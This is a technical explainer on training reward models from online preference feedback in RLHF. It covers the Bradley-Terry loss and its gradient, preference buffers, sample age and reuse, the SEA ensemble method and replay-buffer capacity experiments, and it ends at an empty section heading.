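# Training a Reward Model from Online Preference Feedback: Buffered Pairs, Sample Age and Reuse

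## What online preference training does and what the buffer holds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its responses. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer people will prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In online preference training, new choices keep arriving while both networks train, and they are added to a growing store called the preference buffer.

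Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using Atari games and simulated robots. People compared video clips one or two seconds long. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams now usually repeat the process, continually updating both the preference data and the reward models.

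### The loop

The policy is the language model being trained. It assigns a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$, to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, $r(x, y)$. Engineers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next token, with a small layer that outputs the score. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the response the judge preferred.

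One round of training then runs as follows:

1. The policy receives a prompt and produces two responses.
2. A judge (a person, or a model standing in for one) chooses between them, and the new pair goes into the preference buffer.
3. The reward model takes one or more gradient steps, small changes to its weights that reduce its prediction error, on pairs from the buffer.
4. The policy produces more responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
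5. The next round starts from the changed policy.

In step 4, a penalty usually keeps the policy close to the model it started from. One reason, according to Ziegler and colleagues, is that the reward model's scores are valid only for text similar to its training data.

Theoretical accounts tend to assume a buffer that never shrinks. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each iteration adds one pair, and the reward model at iteration $t$ fits all the pairs from 1 to $t$. Real systems don't always work in strict rounds. Christiano and colleagues, for example, ran policy training, labelling and reward-model training as three simultaneous processes that passed data to one another.

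### From a choice to a loss

A label says only that one response beat another, so training needs a formula that connects two scores to a choice. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which its authors published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it step by step. Suppose that each response has a hidden positive strength, and that the judge prefers the first response with a probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y)}$ gives

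$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any difference between rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. Now let $y$ be the response that the judge actually chose. The difference $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$ is then the margin, and the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is the negative log of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice:

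$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big).$$

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, equivalent to guessing, and a loss of 0.69. A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. If the reward model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, with a margin of −2, the loss is 2.13. Pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or can barely separate therefore dominate both the loss and the gradient.

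The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding any constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged (Li and Yan, 2025, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*). A reward model can therefore learn from preference pairs how far apart two answers are, but the overall level of its scores can drift. Christiano's and Ziegler's teams both rescaled the rewards for this reason.

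The model also idealises how people choose, because it implies that a judge almost never errs when the margin is large. Real raters misclick or misread at some steady rate, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random.

### Offline, periodic and online training

Systems vary widely in how often they repeat the loop. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares three schedules tested at Google DeepMind with a nine-billion-parameter policy and batches of 64 prompts.

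- **Offline training** collects every pair from the starting policy, fits the reward model to that fixed set and then trains the policy. No new labels arrive after that.
- **Periodic training** works in a few large rounds. After every 400 batches, or 25,600 pairs, the team trained a new reward model and a new policy from their initial weights on all the pairs collected so far. Their 200,000 training prompts would last just under eight such rounds.
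- **Online training** updates both networks after every batch of 64, continuing from the current weights. The same prompts would last 3,125 rounds.

Researchers use these terms loosely. Ziegler and colleagues called their system online, but it retrained the reward model only 19 times after the initial fit, at set points during one continuous run of policy training. On the scale above, it is much closer to periodic training.

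Collecting labels during training is meant to reduce distribution shift, the gap between the responses the reward model trained on and those the current policy produces. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start of training in the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same volley indefinitely. The evidence from text is more mixed. On the TL;DR summarisation dataset, Ziegler and colleagues found that human labellers preferred the policy with online data collection 71% of the time. On their simpler task of continuing a text in a given style, 5,000 online labels did no better than 5,000 offline ones, with labellers splitting 50–50 on sentiment and 52–48 on descriptiveness. The need for fresh pairs seems to depend on how much the policy has to change, or on how much data the task needs.

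Asghari and colleagues report a much larger gain. Their best system matched offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. Besides updating often, the system estimated the reward model's uncertainty and sent the judge the pairs where it was greatest. The judge, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, also scored the finished policies. The tenfold figure therefore does not measure the effect of the online schedule alone, or how human readers would rate the result.

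Keeping a buffer of pairs for later batches is optional in online training. In the online system that Asghari and colleagues describe, the reward model updates on each new batch of choices as it arrives.

### What one entry contains

The smallest useful entry is a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, both responses and the label. The label usually simplifies what the judge expressed. Christiano and colleagues stored a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out clips that the person could not compare. *Preference Data*, by Lambert, describes how some projects ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, and then record only a win or loss. Labels are also noisy. When Ziegler's team checked choices among four summaries, they agreed with their hired labellers 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random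 guessing.

An entry can also record where the responses came from. The loss doesn't use these extra fields, but they are easy to save at generation time and some are hard to recover later.

| Optional field | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Round number | Working out a pair's age, removing the oldest pairs, or favouring recent ones when drawing a batch |
| Policy version | Tracing a pair to the exact checkpoint that produced it, and measuring reward-model accuracy separately for each checkpoint's responses |
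| Response log-probabilities | Comparing how likely a response was when the policy produced it with how likely it is now |

The last field supports a technique called importance weighting. For a stored response $y$, the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(y \mid x)}$$

is large if the current policy produces that response more often than the old one did, and close to zero if it has all but stopped producing it. A training system could use the ratio to give more weight to pairs that still resemble current output. The stored value has to come from the distribution that actually produced the text. Asghari and colleagues, for instance, sampled each word-piece from only the five most likely candidates, which changes the probabilities.

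The ratio for a whole response can become extreme because it is the product of the ratios for every token. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites Anthropic's 2022 training runs, in which the average ratio between the trained and the initial policy passed $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. With weights that large, a few pairs would dominate a batch. The log-probabilities may therefore be more useful for detecting distribution shift than for weighting pairs.

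### The preference buffer and the rollout buffer

In reinforcement learning, a "replay buffer" is a store of past experience, but in RLHF the name can refer to either of two stores. One holds pairs with their preference labels, and *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) uses the clearer term "preference buffer" for it. The other, the rollout buffer, holds responses the policy has just produced and the reward model's scores for them, which are used to update the policy.

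The reward model's preference data and the policy's training data differ greatly in size and turnover. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues collected about 60,000 human choices but trained the policy on two million scored responses, over thirty for every choice. Their policy algorithm made four passes over each batch of 512 responses. In the online system of Asghari and colleagues, each cycle generates 2,048 responses across 128 prompts, and the judge sees only 128 of them, as 64 pairs. *ICPL* (2024) describes a baseline for control tasks that trains its reward model on data from only some of its simulated environments, because the policy needs far more experience than the reward model does.

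The contents of the two buffers also go out of date in different ways. The reward model produces the scores in the rollout buffer, so they become obsolete as soon as it changes. A label in the preference buffer records which of two texts a judge chose, and that record stays true when the policy or the reward model changes. An old pair can still become less relevant if the policy no longer writes anything like either response.

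One batch of new pairs can help train both the reward model and the policy. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the loss for its reward models over all the pairs gathered so far, but trains the policy on a fresh batch from its current version. It adds to that policy batch a second set of pairs, which the reward models label. Those labels require no further queries to the judge, but they depend on the current reward models, as rollout scores do.

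### Why anyone stores pairs

The most obvious reason to use a label more than once is that labels are expensive. Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at roughly $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Even in the Atari experiments, where comparisons took seconds and needed no expertise, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour, compared with $25 for computing over the whole run. The case for reuse is weaker when a model does the judging, but it still holds. Liu and colleagues used an automatic judge and found that generating and labelling responses were still the slow parts of their system.

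Neighbouring rounds also resemble each other because the policy changes by only a few gradient steps between them. Its responses keep much the same length, tone and habitual mistakes even when the prompts are new. A reward model trained only on the latest batch therefore learns from a narrow range of text, and mixing in older pairs widens that range. For language models, this is an inference from how the loop works. Christiano and colleagues suspected a related problem in their Atari runs. Their contractors labelled at uneven rates, which may have concentrated the labels on a few kinds of game situation, and they offered this as one possible reason why human labels often did slightly worse than synthetic ones.

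Finally, a reward model rarely learns all it can from a label in one gradient step. Steps are kept small because a large step towards one noisy label could undo what the model had learned from others. Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model for 200 epochs, or complete passes, over the first labels before their Atari agents began to train. But that network started untrained, while a reward model built on a language model starts with a great deal of relevant knowledge. Lambert says such models are most commonly trained for a single epoch to avoid overfitting, which means each pair is used in only one gradient step. The case for reusing pairs is therefore weaker for language models than for game-playing agents.

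Keeping pairs has two drawbacks, which grow with sample age and reuse count. A pair's sample age is the number of rounds since the policy produced its responses. As it rises, the pair becomes less informative about the policy's current responses. A pair's reuse count is the number of gradient steps in which it has appeared. As it rises, the reward model has more opportunity to memorise the pair, including any mistake in its label.

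## How a batch of stored pairs updates the reward model

Each gradient step uses the average gradient over a batch of pairs from the preference buffer. The size of each pair's gradient depends on its margin.

### The gradient for one pair

Write $\Delta = r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)$ for the margin between the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected one $y^-$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The Bradley-Terry loss is then $L = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$. The derivative of the sigmoid is $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, so

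$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\frac{\sigma(\Delta)\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))}{\sigma(\Delta)} = -(1-\sigma(\Delta)).$$

The parameters affect the margin through both scores. Applying the chain rule gives the gradient for the pair:

$$\nabla_\phi L = -(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y^+) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y^-)\big).$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which raises the score of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, the pair's gradient weight, scales this change and equals the probability the reward model gave that the rejected response would be preferred.

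| Margin | Probability given to the judge's choice | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A pair with a margin of −4 therefore has about 55 times the gradient weight of a pair with a margin of 4. Suppose a batch of 128 pairs contains 118 with a margin of 4 and ten with a margin of −4. Those ten make up 8% of the batch but account for 82% of the total gradient weight.

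Giving badly predicted pairs more weight helps when the judge was right, because the reward model has the most to learn from them. If the judge misclicked, the mistake also has a large effect on the update, because the loss doesn't distinguish mistaken labels from correct ones. No pair's gradient weight can exceed 1, which limits the damage.

A pair's influence depends on both its gradient weight and the difference between its two responses' score gradients. If the responses are nearly identical, their score gradients nearly cancel, and the pair has little effect even with a weight of 0.5.

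Random disagreement between judges also does less harm than a single mislabelled pair might suggest, as long as new labels keep arriving. Take two fixed responses, let $d$ be the first one's score minus the second one's, and suppose that judges prefer the first with probability $p$. A vote for the first response pushes $d$ up with strength $1-\sigma(d)$, and a vote for the second pushes it down with strength $\sigma(d)$. The average push is

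$$p\,(1-\sigma(d)) - (1-p)\,\sigma(d) = p - \sigma(d).$$

It reaches zero when the reward model's predicted probability matches the real one. If judges prefer the first response 75% of the time, $d$ should settle at about 1.1.

A preference buffer weakens this balancing effect because it normally holds only one label for each pair. Every draw of that pair pushes the margin in the same direction, and the push never quite reaches zero, however large the margin grows. Any correction has to come from other pairs with similar responses.

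### How SEA trains on stored pairs

SEA ("sample-efficient alignment"), an algorithm by Liu and colleagues, is one of the clearer published examples of a language-model system that trains a reward model this way. They built the open-source framework oat to run it.

SEA's reward model has one transformer with 0.4 billion parameters and, on top of it, twenty small networks called heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. The transformer converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and each head converts that list into its own score. The transformer is frozen, meaning training never changes it, so a stored response produces the same list of numbers in every round. Each gradient step adjusts only the heads, so training on old pairs again takes little compute.

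The policy learns differently from the one in the standard loop. SEA uses a direct optimiser, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one without computing a reward. The reward model's main job is to choose which pairs to send to the judge. One round works as follows:

1. The policy writes 20 candidate responses to each of 128 prompts.
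2. For each prompt, SEA picks a head at random and selects the candidate that this head scores highest.
3. It pairs that response with the candidate for which the twenty heads differ most in their predicted preference.
4. The judge labels most of the pairs, and these go into the preference buffer. Heads chosen at random label the rest, which stay out of the buffer.
5. The heads train on $m = 5$ batches drawn at random from all the judge-labelled pairs collected so far.
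6. The policy trains on the current round's pairs only, including those labelled by the heads.

Liu and colleagues want the policy to be trained on pairs generated by its latest version, citing evidence that direct optimisers work better on such data. They do not discuss whether the reward model might also benefit from favouring recent pairs.

According to the appendix, using five batches ($m = 5$) "suffices to achieve reasonable accuracy", but the appendix gives no accuracy figures and doesn't compare five with other values. The setting seems to have worked, but this isn't evidence that five is better than one or twenty.

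Drawing from the whole history should also help the heads retain what they learned from earlier responses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such systems can suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as its data changes. They leave the problem to future work and don't measure how much SEA's buffer prevents it.

### Why the heads need to stay different

An ensemble is a group of models, here called heads, that make separate predictions for the same input. Comparing their predictions can distinguish a close call between two responses from a lack of knowledge. If all twenty heads give the first response a 70% chance of winning, they agree that the judge will probably, but not certainly, choose it. If ten heads give it 90% and the other ten give it 50%, the average is still 70%, but the heads disagree, and a label would show which group is closer to the truth.

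When the heads disagree about a pair, its label mainly corrects the heads that ranked it wrongly. If half the heads give the pair a margin of 2 and the other half give it −2, the correct heads receive a gradient weight of 0.12 and the wrong heads 0.88, about seven times as much. After a few steps the heads agree, so SEA is less likely to query similar pairs.

That process works only if the heads disagree where they lack data. Their first predictions vary because they start with different random weights. But they all learn from the same buffer, and long training could bring their predictions together everywhere, including on responses unlike any the judge has evaluated. SEA counters this by penalizing the distance between each head's current and initial weights. Where the stored pairs give strong evidence, the Bradley-Terry loss outweighs the penalty and the heads come to agree. Elsewhere,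 each head's predictions stay close to its initial ones, so the heads still disagree.

As printed in the paper, the loss for the ensemble is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{20} \big(L_k - \lambda\,\|\phi_k - \phi_k^0\|\big),$$

where $L_k$ is the average Bradley-Terry loss for head $k$, $\phi_k^0$ is that head's initial weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint. Training minimises this loss, so subtracting the distance would drive the heads away from their starting points, while the accompanying text describes a pull towards them. The paper that SEA takes the idea from, by Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, adds the distance to the loss. Published code for this kind of ensemble also describes the term as a prior towards the initial weights. Anyone implementing SEA from the equation should use a plus sign.

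SEA fixes the strength of the pull, $\lambda$, at 0.5, a value chosen by a coarse search. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead divide $\lambda$ by the total number of labels collected, so the pull after 3,200 labels is one hundredth as strong as after the first 32. The starting weights then act like a first guess that counts for less as more labels come in.

Ensembles can also make the policy more cautious in RLHF. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) builds its ensemble from LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a large network, and penalises uncertainty while the policy trains. The paper attributes over-optimisation mainly to reward models that give confident high scores to unfamiliar responses. Disagreement between its reward models therefore discourages the policy from producing a response, whereas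 in SEA it is a reason to send the response to the judge.

### Why SEA never stores its own labels

The judge labels all of the first 1,000 samples. After that, SEA aims for the judge to label 70% of the policy's training pairs and the heads to produce synthetic labels for the other 30%. Liu and colleagues keep the synthetic pairs out of the buffer so that the reward model learns only from real judgements.

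If a head labels a pair by choosing the response it already scores higher, the margin is positive from the start, and the gradient update increases it. The head grows more confident without any new information, and if its ranking was wrong, the mistake becomes harder to correct.

Sampling the label from the head's own predicted probability would avoid this bias but wouldn't teach the head anything. Then $p = \sigma(d)$, so the average push $p - \sigma(d)$ is zero and the label adds only noise.

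An ensemble has another problem, because a label from one head would also train the other nineteen and pull their predictions towards that head's. This would reduce the disagreement that SEA uses to choose pairs. Storing the label would make this worse, because the heads could keep training on it long after the head that produced it had changed.

None of this rules out using synthetic labels to train the policy, which has a different task. SEA searches only the 20 candidates the policy writes, so it can't find a response the policy never proposes. Training on labels from individual heads makes the policy more likely to propose responses that those heads score highly. The policy can still learn a head's mistakes, but the next round's synthetic labels come from updated heads.

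Liu and colleagues compare this arrangement to Dyna, a reinforcement learning design from 1990. Dyna learns a model of its environment from real experience and then trains the agent on both real experience and experience generated by the model. SEA's reward model corresponds to the environment model, and the judge's labels correspond to the real experience.

### What the SEA experiments measured

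The experiments used Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The judge, or oracle, was a publicly available reward model with 8 billion parameters. Each run could query the judge at most 50,000 times, and the team repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

SEA produced better summaries than both offline training and ordinary online training at all three model sizes and with all three direct optimisers tested. Liu and colleagues report that it was two to five times as sample-efficient, measured by the queries needed to reach a given win rate against reference summaries. The ordinary online method was passive, meaning it sent the judge two responses sampled from the policy without choosing among candidates.

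SEA also did better than two other methods that choose their queries, active preference learning (APL) and exploratory preference optimisation (XPO). APL learned much faster than the passive method at 1 billion parameters but only slightly faster at 6.9 billion. XPO gave a small improvement at the smallest size and none at the larger ones.

As in the experiments of Asghari and colleagues, the same model labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the win rates don't measure how human readers would rate the summaries. The oracle also always gives the same answer to the same comparison, so the buffer contained no random labelling errors of the kind that can dominate a batch. This may make reuse look safer than it would be with human labels.

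A smaller test partly addresses the second point. The team replaced the oracle with GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as the judge. The learning curves became more erratic, possibly because the judge's answers were less consistent, but SEA still learned most efficiently and finished highest. APL started quickly and then fell behind the passive method. The test didn't vary how often the heads reuse a pair, so it can't show whether less replay would work better with noisy labels.

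The clearest evidence about the source of SEA's advantage comes from an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. The team ran it with DPO on the 1-billion-parameter model. Using the heads to choose pairs gave better results than passive selection, and training the policy on the heads' synthetic labels improved them further. Both changes therefore contributed to the reported gain, although the paper emphasises the first.

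Another set of variants isolates the effect of active selection more cleanly. These variants also used the reward model at test time, sampling several responses from the policy and returning the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. One version chose its training pairs passively and another actively, and the active version still did better. Both versions trained a policy and a reward model, with the reward model learning from the judge's labels, so having a reward model can't explain the difference.

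No variant removed the buffer, limited it to recent pairs or changed the number of batches per round. The experiments show that a system with replay can learn efficiently, but not how much replay contributed.

The choice of pairs affects what the buffer contains. Liu and colleagues tested a version intended for live products, where users see both responses and neither should be bad. It chose each response by taking the one that a randomly selected head scored highest. Users would have seen better responses during training, as intended, but the policy improved more slowly than with SEA's usual method, which accepts a weaker second response if the heads disagree about it. They attribute this to the smaller gradient that the policy gets from two similarly good responses. The reward model's gradient would also be smaller, because the score gradients of two similar responses largely cancel.

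### An earlier system with an unchanging policy

SEA builds on the work of Dwaracherla and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford University, who trained an ensemble reward model online but never updated the language model. Their system improved its answers by sampling 100 responses from Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and returning the one the reward model scored highest. Keeping the language model fixed avoided the computation and instability of training it. It also makes the work a useful test of how a reward model learns from a buffer, because changes in the language model can't affect the result.

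Each round began with 32 prompts from Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness. The system generated 100 candidates for each prompt, chose two and sent them to a simulated judge based on the much larger Gemini Pro. The new pairs went into a first-in, first-out buffer, which removes the oldest pairs when full. The reward model trained on random batches from this buffer before the next round.

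| | SEA | Dwaracherla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Updated every round | Never updated |
| Heads on the frozen network | 20 | 10 |
| Pairs stored | All judge-labelled pairs | The latest 3,200, from 100 rounds |
| Batches drawn per round | 5, with no comparison reported | 1, 10 and 100 compared |
| Judge | Always gives the same answer | Chooses at random, using Bradley-Terry probabilities |

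The buffer held at most 3,200 pairs, so at the end of a run of 40,000 queries it contained only the latest 8% of the labels. Yet the usual reason for discarding old pairs barely applied, because Gemini Nano kept producing the same kinds of response throughout. Old and new pairs still differed somewhat, because updates to the reward model changed which two candidates the system selected. The paper reports results for only one buffer size, so it doesn't show whether keeping every pair would have been better.

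The team compared 1, 10 and 100 gradient steps per round. Once the buffer was full, a new pair appeared in an average of about 1, 10 or 100 steps, respectively, before leaving it. The best number of steps depended on how the system chose its pairs. Infomax, which picks the two responses whose predicted preference is most uncertain, benefited from more steps. With the other methods, performance eventually got worse as steps increased, which the team attributes to overfitting.

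This is more direct evidence on reuse than anything in the SEA paper, but it is limited. The appendix describes the pattern in one sentence, without giving win rates for the different settings or explaining why infomax was the exception. Perhaps the pairs infomax chose covered a wider range of responses and took longer to memorise. The result at least makes it unlikely that one replay ratio suits every method of choosing pairs, even with the same reward model and judge.

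Labelling noise probably contributed to the overfitting. When given the same query twice, the simulated judge gave the same answer only about 62% of the time on average, so at least a quarter of its labels went against the response it was more likely to prefer. A reward model trained repeatedly on those labels would have had many opportunities to learn the judge's random choices, which SEA's deterministic oracle never made.

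As in SEA, the largest reported gain came from choosing pairs well. The best method, double Thompson sampling, picks two heads at random and compares the response each one scores highest. With about a tenth as many queries, it matched what passive selection achieved with 30,000. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell well behind, possibly because it kept selecting responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor. The team averaged these results over five random seeds and measured them on 2,048 new prompts, again using the simulated judge's scores.

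In one example, the judge preferred the first of two responses to a prompt 57.5% of the time, a score difference of only 0.30. Both a single reward model and the ensemble ranked the responses wrongly at some point in training. The ensemble's range of uncertainty still included the right answer, and its prediction eventually recovered, while the single model's prediction was still wrong after 40,000 queries.

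The ensemble was no better at predicting individual choices overall, but it did better when the team scored predictions for several related queries together. This joint score tests whether a model's uncertainty reflects that an error on one query would mean errors on the others. Adding heads improved the system up to about ten, and gains beyond that were small.

Every method in the study eventually stopped improving. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reward model, although making the heads larger had brought no substantial benefit in a separate test with a single reward model. Liu and colleagues found a similar plateau when they ran a version of SEA with a fixed policy, and they attribute it to the policy. Once the reward model has learned to pick the best of the available candidates, more labels can't improve the candidates themselves. Updating the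 policy removes that limit, but the responses in the buffer gradually stop resembling those the policy now generates.

Both papers date from 2024 and used small models. The oat package still includes SEA, which *oat-llm* lists alongside APL and XPO. In 2026, Asghari and colleagues reported that they needed fewer labels with a reward model updated on each new batch, which suggests that active selection can work well without a large store of old pairs. None of these papers compares the same active system with and without replay.

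## Buffer size, eviction and sampling: how old pairs get and how often they are used

Four settings control how old the pairs in a training batch are and how often each pair is reused. Capacity is the number of pairs the buffer can hold. The eviction rule determines which pair is removed when the buffer is full, and the sampling rule determines which pairs go into each batch. The replay ratio is the number of pairs drawn for training per newly labelled pair. *Reverb* (Cassirer, Barth-Maron and colleagues, 2021) describes a storage system for reinforcement learning that lets engineers set all four separately.

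The replay ratio alone determines how many times a pair is used on average. If a system draws five pairs for every new one, it trains on each pair five times on average. Buffer capacity, eviction and sampling determine how evenly those uses are spread across pairs and how old the pairs are when they are used.

Holding the replay ratio steady is harder when labelling and training run independently. Reverb blocks new entries or new draws whenever the ratio leaves a chosen range. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the labelling rate fell in inverse proportion to training time. If the reward model trained at a constant speed, its replay ratio would have doubled each time the training time doubled.

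### Keeping every pair

The simplest buffer never removes anything and draws every stored pair with equal probability. Suppose each round adds $B$ new pairs and then trains on $m$ batches of $B$ pairs. At round $t$ the buffer holds $tB$ pairs and the system makes $mB$ draws, so each pair can expect $m/t$ uses in that round. A pair from round $s$ stays available from then until the final round $T$, which gives it an expected total of

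$$\sum_{t=s}^{T}\frac{m}{t} = m\,(H_T - H_{s-1}), \qquad H_n = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n, \quad H_0 = 0.$$

For example, SEA draws $m = 5$ batches per round from a growing store. With 50,000 pairs in batches of 128, a run lasts 390 rounds.

| Round that produced the pair | Expected uses by round 390 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 195 | 3.5 |
| 390 | 0.01 |

This is an idealised calculation, not a measurement. Liu and colleagues store only about 70% of each round's pairs after the first 1,000 samples, so if their reward-model batches also hold 128 pairs, the actual replay ratio is closer to seven than five.

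Although each draw gives every pair in the buffer the same chance, the oldest tenth of the pairs receives about a third of all draws, and the newer half receives about 15%. The probability that a pair from round $s$ is never drawn is roughly $(s/T)^m$, which averages $1/(m+1)$ across the run. With $m = 5$, about one label in six, or some 8,300 labels, has had no effect on the reward model when the run stops. Most of these come from the last rounds. A final pass over the unused pairs would train the reward model on them, but too late to influence the policy's training.

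The average age of a uniformly drawn pair also keeps rising. It is $(t-1)/2$ rounds at round $t$, or 194.5 rounds at round 390.

### Keeping only the latest rounds

When a first-in, first-out buffer holds $C$ rounds of data and is full, each stored pair can expect $m/C$ uses per round. It stays for $C$ rounds, so its expected total is

$$C \times \frac{m}{C} = m.$$

Stored pairs range in age from 0 to $C-1$, with a mean of $(C-1)/2$. The capacity $C$ therefore controls age and the replay ratio controls reuse, so an engineer can adjust age and reuse independently.

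With $C = 10$ and $m = 5$, each pair is used on average half a time per round and five times in total, and the mean age is 4.5 rounds, except near the start and end of the run. First-round pairs are used 14.6 times on average because the buffer is nearly empty at first, and the run ends before pairs from the last nine rounds would be evicted.

Random draws also scatter the counts around five. About 0.7% of pairs leave the buffer unused, and about 3% appear ten times or more.

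By the same formula, the 100-round buffer of Dwaracherla and colleagues had a mean age of 49.5 rounds once it filled up.

Choosing a buffer's capacity mainly means deciding how old its preference pairs can get. Memory is rarely a reason to keep the buffer small. A prompt and two medium-length responses take a few kilobytes as text, so 50,000 pairs fit in a few hundred megabytes.

Removing a random pair instead of the oldest also keeps the average at $m$ uses per pair, but a few pairs stay for a long time while others are removed almost at once. When the buffer holds ten rounds of pairs, the mean age rises from 4.5 to about 9.5 rounds.

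### Keeping a random sample of the whole run

Reservoir sampling keeps a fixed number of pairs, $K$, as a fair sample of everything collected so far. It stores the first $K$ pairs. When the $n$th pair arrives, the system admits it with probability $K/n$ and, if it gets in, removes a stored pair at random. Suppose every earlier pair had a probability of $K/(n-1)$ of being in the buffer. A stored pair survives the new arrival with probability $1 - 1/n$, so its chance of still being there becomes

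$$\frac{K}{n-1}\times\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{K}{n}.$$

That matches the new pair's chance, so old and new pairs remain equally likely to be in the sample.

If the buffer has room for $C$ rounds, a pair is present at a later round $t$ with probability $C/t$, and each pair present is used $m/C$ times on average. The expected number of uses is therefore $m/t$, the same as in the unlimited store, and the mean age is also the same.

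But these uses are concentrated on far fewer pairs. In the 390-round example where the buffer holds ten rounds of pairs, it ends with 1,280 of nearly 50,000 pairs. A first-round pair that survives to the end is used about 205 times on average. The average for all first-round pairs is still 33, because most are evicted much earlier.

Reservoir sampling also rejects about 88% of labelled pairs over the whole run, and by the final round it admits only about three of the 128 new ones. That might be acceptable for simulated experience, which is easy to generate, but it would waste most of a human labelling budget unless the reward model trained on each new batch before the buffer filtered it.

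### How Atari experiments separated capacity from age

Enlarging a replay buffer usually changes both the amount of data available and its age. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, separated the two using agents that learned to play Atari games. Each stored item was a transition, meaning one step of play with its reward.

Their definitions differ slightly from those for preference pairs. They measured age in gradient steps, and defined the replay ratio as gradient steps per new transition. The three quantities are then tied together:

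$$\text{age of the oldest item} = \text{capacity} \times \text{replay ratio}.$$

The usual setup stores a million transitions and takes one gradient step per four new ones, so its oldest transition is 250,000 gradient steps old. Multiplying the number of gradient steps per new transition by the batch size gives the number of draws per new transition. The Atari agent in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used the same capacity and update rate with batches of 32, so it made eight draws per new transition. Its separate preference buffer received only 6,800 labels over the whole run.

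Fedus and colleagues tested 18 combinations of capacity and maximum age on 14 games, with three random seeds each. Their agent was Rainbow, an improved version of the deep Q-network (DQN). With maximum age fixed at 250,000 steps, cutting capacity from one million transitions to 100,000 reduced the median score by 70%, and raising it to ten million improved the score by 18%. With capacity fixed at one million, raising the maximum age to 2.5 million steps reduced the score by 57%, and lowering the maximum age to 25,000 steps improved the score by 17%.

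More variety and fresher data both seemed to help, except that at the largest capacity, reducing the maximum age from 2.5 million to 250,000 steps made the median result worse. This happened because scores fell sharply in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and an agent trained only on recent play seemed unable to find them.

These gains required more data, which is a bigger problem when the data are preference labels. Every agent took the same number of gradient steps, so a buffer with ten times the capacity and the same maximum age had to fill ten times as fast, which meant collecting ten times as much experience. An Atari simulator can easily generate that much, but a reward model would need ten times as many labels.

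The benefit of capacity also depended on the learning algorithm. Increasing the buffer from one million to ten million transitions did not improve DQN's performance, whether the replay ratio or the maximum age was held fixed. Further tests showed that the difference came from n-step returns, which are training targets that add the rewards from several steps of play to the agent's own estimate of later rewards. A reward model has no such targets, because its labels don't depend on its own predictions. The relationship between capacity, age and replay ratio also holds for preference buffers, but the effects are probably different in size.

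### Favouring new pairs

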